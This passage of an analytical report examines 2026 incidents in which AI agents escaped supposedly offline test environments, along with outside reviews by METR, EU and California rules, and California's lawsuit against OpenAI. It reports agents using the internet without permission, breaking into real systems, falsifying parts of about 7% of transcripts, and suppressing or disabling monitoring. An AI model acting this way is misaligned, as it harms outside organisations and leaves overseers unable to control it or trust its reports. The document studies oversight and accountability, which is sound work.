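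| **Time** | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable by agreement | Access announced 15 October; results published 5 November |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Not announced | Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| **Payment** | None, but free computing credits | Not announced | Not announced |
| **Scope** | Agents' behaviour, mainly from 7 to 13 July | All four incidents | How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic |

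The terms for investigating Anthropic's incidents are better on time than those at OpenAI were, and perhaps on scope. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR can also question Anthropic's employees, whereas Wijk and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings. But an agreement with Anthropic can't require Irregular to hand over its own records, which METR may need to determine who misunderstood whom about the internet connection.

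METR had apparently published no findings on these incidents by early December 2026. If the eight-week period began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, it ended on 4 November, so the two sides may have extended it. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident but was still working out the scope in August, and no results seem to have followed.

Reviewers with more access may be able to publish less of what they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto their review but redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more private information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did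 so to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable aim, but readers can't follow METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement.

Readers also need to know how far the reviewers depend on the company. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments, but it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and tokens (an allowance for running their models), which it uses in its research. Even an unpaid reviewer may hesitate to offend a company whose cooperation it will need next time.

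Even full access doesn't guarantee accurate records. At OpenAI, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated.

### Irregular's account and its critics

Outsiders can test a company's account only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. In early August, a reporter asked Irregular whether the fault in its tests had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and there were "no current open issues". The company would not say whether "issues" meant faulty test environments or undisclosed incidents. Google's case became public about six weeks later. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but its answer could easily have led readers to believe that no more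 cases would emerge.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticized the post-mortem that Irregular published later that month. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He pointed out that it gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no criteria for judging whether they had worked. Irregular gave the number of incidents only in words such as "several" and "a handful". It reported a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but not how many simulations it ran, so there could have been up to 9 incidents in 100,000 simulations or up to 99 in a million.

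Woodward also found Irregular's account inconsistent. Irregular called the cases "not materially separate incidents", but then linked internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. It suggested three reasons why an invented company had shared a real company's web address: Irregular's staff had made an oversight, the real site was little known, and somebody can register a matching address after a test has been designed. Woodward argued that continually rechecking the environments would directly address only the last of these. That seems slightly harsh, since a second check might also catch an address that the first check missed.

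Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the post-mortem. It says it will publish a white paper on securing such tests.

AISI's report on its own incident is easier to check. AISI named the models, counted the runs and the unsanctioned actions, and said when it detected them. If METR finds a twentieth action, readers will know AISI's count of 19 was wrong.

The problem goes beyond Irregular. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because they don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to auditing claims about a model's intentions,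 but it applies much less to a claim such as "this environment has no route to the internet", which an outside engineer could start testing today.

### What the EU Code and California's law require

Most of this outside scrutiny has depended on companies' consent. Anthropic says it and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The EU and California also have binding rules, but neither fits the incidents of 2026 very well.

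The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

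Under the Code, a company must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting such a model on the market. The company has to justify why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are re-test triggers in all but name. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

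- one of the stated conditions coming true;
- a material change in the model's abilities or in the tools it can use;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one.

The company must also update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators in most cases. A company that treats a failure as impossible could still leave it off the list of conditions, because the Code requires only the conditions that the company can reasonably foresee.

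The Code is weaker on tests of unreleased models. Companies are supposed to assess risks throughout a model's life, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board ran on an unreleased research model, so there may have been no Model Report to update.

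California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, explicitly including risks from their own internal use of models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

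An internal evaluation could count as internal use, but under SB 53 a single incident is "catastrophic" only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. None of the incidents in 2026 came close to either threshold. A developer could therefore comply with the law without reporting that a test environment it believed was offline had an open connection.

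The law's duty to report incidents has similar limits. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count. But this must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents met both conditions. The public might never learn whether the company reported the incident, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public-records law.

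### Was the attack foreseeable?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two much older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight.

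Bonta writes in the same complaint that the models "do not behave predictably". The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI could have foreseen that one of tens of thousands of agents would probably find a way out, even if it didn't know which agent or which flaw. So the flaw being previously unknown doesn't show that the escape was unforeseeable. KQED points out that the models had been told to hack but not to escape. That helps OpenAI if the question is what it intended, but much less if the question is what it should have expected.

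The state's case is strongest for the period after May, when OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission. By restarting the evaluation on 7 July, the company took a risk it had reason to expect from its own records. For the period before May, California would have to rely more on general knowledge of what such models could do. OpenAI might be able to defend itself against the charge that it acted "knowingly" by showing that it sincerely believed the sandbox was secure, but this would not show that the belief was reasonable. The same defence might not work against the charge of misleading the public, because under California's unfair competition law the state doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive.

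OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first argument could hurt OpenAI, since a danger known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. But the other laboratories disclosed their incidents with Irregular only after the attack, so those disclosures can't show what OpenAI should have known on 7 July.

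The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The totals don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and no court has yet tested these allegations.

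California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, although it could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost the company far more.

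### Disclosure and the fear of being sued

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its test runs after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which is good evidence for disclosure. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have waited months to search its records, and the organisations its models had broken into might still not know.

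But a company that publishes its safety findings also gives plaintiffs more to quote against it. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites the company's later research, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The same worry applies to private records. If a developer writes in a safety case that "the shared package service may have a flaw", and a model then escapes through that service, the sentence is evidence that the escape was foreseeable. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers not to write down possible flaws.

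Whether that advice would save money depends on what the engineers do with their doubts. Suppose a developer would have to pay $10 million if a test harmed an outsider, or $20 million if its files also showed that staff had foreseen the failure. Writing down the doubt reduces the expected bill if it leads staff to cut the chance of failure by more than half. If they write it down and change nothing, the expected bill doubles. A developer faces the most liability if it records a danger and ignores it, which is also the worst way to use a safety case. The risk of liability could still discourage honest records if lawyers don't trust the engineers to act on them. The California suit is only weeks old, so it's too early to tell how AI companies will respond.

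Aviation has partly separated learning from blame. In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA. People suing for damages also cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence. Similar rules for AI could protect reports of near misses. But if they also protected every internal record of a doubt, they could hide the best evidence that a company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. The rule on the board's conclusions avoids much of this problem because courts can still hear the facts its investigators collected.
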